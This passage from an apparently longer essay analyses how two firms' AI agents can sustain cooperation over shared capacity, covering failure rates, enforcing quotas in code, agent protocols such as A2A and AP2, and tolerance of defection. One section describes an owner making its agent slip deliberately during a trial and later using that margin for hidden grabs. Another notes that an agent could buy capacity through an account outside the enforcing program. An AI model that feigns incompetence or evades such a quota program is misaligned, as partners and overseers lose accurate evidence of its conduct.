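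Real agents often depart from the baseline assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that long tasks fail more often than this baseline predicts. One model completed 75.8 percent of short tasks, which predicts 33 percent for tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2 percent of those. The averages over all ten models show the opposite pattern. The models completed 76.3 percent of short tasks, which predicts about 34 percent for long ones, but they completed 50.5 percent.

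There is better evidence that a step becomes harder when it is part of a longer task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The later steps may have been harder in themselves, but Zhao avoided this problem by comparing the same first steps in shorter and longer versions of a task. In four experiments with two open models, accuracy on those steps was lower when the task had twice as many steps. The longer prompt explained much of the drop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes outcomes as "bimodal", with runs going either well or catastrophically wrong.

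One reason is that agents can fail to correct their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but the response never removed the error. The sample excludes successful runs, including any in which agents corrected their mistakes.

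For the two firms, a stored mistake is more dangerous than a momentary one. If an agent wrongly records that the other has grabbed, it may rely on that record for the rest of the day. If it instead reads the provider's usage figures again before every order, it has a new chance to be right each time.

### When both agents fail together

If each agent complies 90 percent of the time, both comply in 81 percent of rounds when their slips are independent and in 90 percent when their slips always coincide. Coinciding slips look better, and they also give the agents fewer occasions to retaliate.

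But both agents grab at once in 10 percent of rounds if their slips coincide, compared with 1 percent if their slips are independent. Two large orders together could crash a fragile service. If a crash lowers each firm's payoff by another 10, and the agents hold back except when they slip, the average payoff is 2.7 with independent slips and 1.8 with coinciding ones. Firms that share a fragile service therefore have a reason to use different models, while firms that worry mainly about retaliation might prefer the same one.

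### Putting the commitment into code

The firms can reduce the slip rate more directly by letting the agent choose and having ordinary software carry out the choice. Before each hour, the agent decides whether to hold back. A short program then works out the quota, places the order, and refuses any later request that would exceed the quota. If the agent doesn't answer in time, the program orders the quota.

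This removes slips such as forgetting a promise, miscalculating the quota, doing steps in the wrong order and changing course halfway through. The default also turns lapses caused by a timeout into cooperation. If an agent slips in 10 percent of rounds, and four out of five slips occur in carrying out its choice, the program reduces the slip rate to 2 percent. This raises cooperation under the most generous tit-for-tat from 85 to 97 percent.

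The program should also number the orders. Conventional software can safely repeat a request after a failure because the repeat carries the same number, so the receiver ignores it if the original arrived. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes the request anew each time and may word it differently, so a number derived from the wording may change too. An agent that retries an order could then buy twice and appear to have grabbed.

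Other slips remain:

- The agent can misunderstand the situation and choose to grab when its policy says to hold back.
- The program can receive a wrong usage figure and apply the rule correctly to it.
- The agent can buy capacity through another account that the program does not control.
- The program itself can contain an error, which will recur every time the same conditions arise.

Code also makes it easier for firms to prove to each other how they will behave, because a program of a few dozen lines that enforces a quota is simple enough to analyse, unlike a large language model. If the program enforces the whole commitment and the agent cannot override it, even the strict proof condition in the last column of the first table can allow cooperation. The other firm still needs assurance that every order goes through the program, and the cooperation rate still depends on any failures outside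 the program.

### What agent protocols provide

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish between mechanisms that detect a violation, those that enforce a rule, and those that help people recover afterwards, and argue that no single type is enough. Several protocols and draft standards for agents now provide some of these mechanisms.

The most general protocol is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025 so that agents from different organisations could delegate tasks to each other. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that each task has a tracked state, such as "working", "completed" or "failed", and that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so a firm sees the state that agent reports but not its model, memory or plan. Each agent also publishes a card that describes who it is and what it can do. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A,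 explains how to sign a card so that others can detect changes to it. The signature proves where the card came from but doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave as the card describes.

A2A's records are also weak evidence in a dispute. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, note that its tracing extension labels related messages but does not create a log that would reveal tampering. *PCM* (2026) proposes a separate service, outside the agent's control, that records the agent's actions and attaches the relevant records to its claims. An agent that claimed to have stayed within its quota would have to show the order. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a checker between two A2A agents that returns any message that breaks the rules of the negotiation, such as an offer after the deadline. The checker can stop slips during the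 negotiation, but not when the agents carry out the agreement.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), available as an extension of A2A, comes closest to putting commitments into code. Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs constraints in advance. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant and the payment provider check it against those constraints. These checks must run in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the rest of the merchant's communication. Signed authorisations and receipts can serve as evidence later, although the specification leaves dispute handling to others.

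AP2 protects a buyer from its own agent and a seller from unauthorised orders. It does not bind two buyers to each other or cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. But developers can define new constraints if they specify how to evaluate them, so each firm could sign one that limits its agent to the quota. The provider would then reject a larger order, whether or not the agent had slipped.

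Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain deal with payment and reputation. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an escrow in which a client deposits money for a job and a designated evaluator decides whether the worker gets it. The evaluator can be a program, so the firms could each use such a job to pay the other for holding back, with a program that reads the provider's usage figures as the evaluator. The client can also be the evaluator, but then it could refuse to pay.

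The escrow rightly refunds the client if the worker never delivers. But the client can also reclaim the money if the worker delivers and the evaluator then misses the deadline, so an honest worker can go unpaid because of the evaluator's lapse. If this happens 5 percent of the time, the payment for holding back must rise from 1 to about 1.05 to keep cooperation worthwhile. The standard also makes a wrong rejection final.

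According to Kang and Diponegoro, the other draft, ERC-8004, provides public registries for ratings of agents and for independent checks of their work. Ratings warn future partners, but they have the same sampling problem as the firms' own records and do not show which failures were accidents.

### How much to tolerate

The main objection to tolerance is that it rewards feigned incompetence. Suppose the firms base each agent's allowance on a trial, and one owner makes its agent slip 10 percent of the time during the trial. The owner then reduces real slips to 2 percent and uses the other 8 percentage points for deliberate grabs. The owner gains 0.08 a round and the other firm loses 0.24. More testing does not solve this, because a test can show that an agent is able to perform well but not that it is unable to do better.

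Apologies and explanations don't separate accidents from cheating either. In *From Apology to Action*, Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated, and Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited, then defected.

Strict terms, by contrast, turn accidents into conflict. If each agent slips 5 percent of the time and the firms end cooperation after the first grab, the bargain lasts about ten rounds on average. Each firm then gets 1.1 a round instead of the 2.9 it would get if both overlooked accidents. That loss of 1.8 is twelve times the 0.15 a firm loses when the other side adds deliberate grabs in 5 percent of rounds. An owner that expects this response also has a strong reason to conceal its agent's slips instead of reporting and fixing them.

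Strictness makes more sense if a firm can easily find another partner, because when it ends a bargain it loses only the time needed to start a new one. It also makes sense if a single defection could do irreparable harm. Neither condition holds for two firms that depend on the same provider and will meet again in an hour.

The firms do best to charge for every grab but be slow to end the relationship. A firm pays a fee each time its agent grabs, whatever the reason, and the allowance does not depend on how badly the agent performed in its trial. The firms suspend the contract only when an agent's record would be very unlikely at the agreed slip rate, and they resume it after a fixed period. This partly answers the question Oesterheld raised with Filan about how much to punish a partner that defects 5 percent more often. If the firms can charge for each defection, a partner that defects in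 an additional 5 percent of rounds should pay the fee for each of those rounds.
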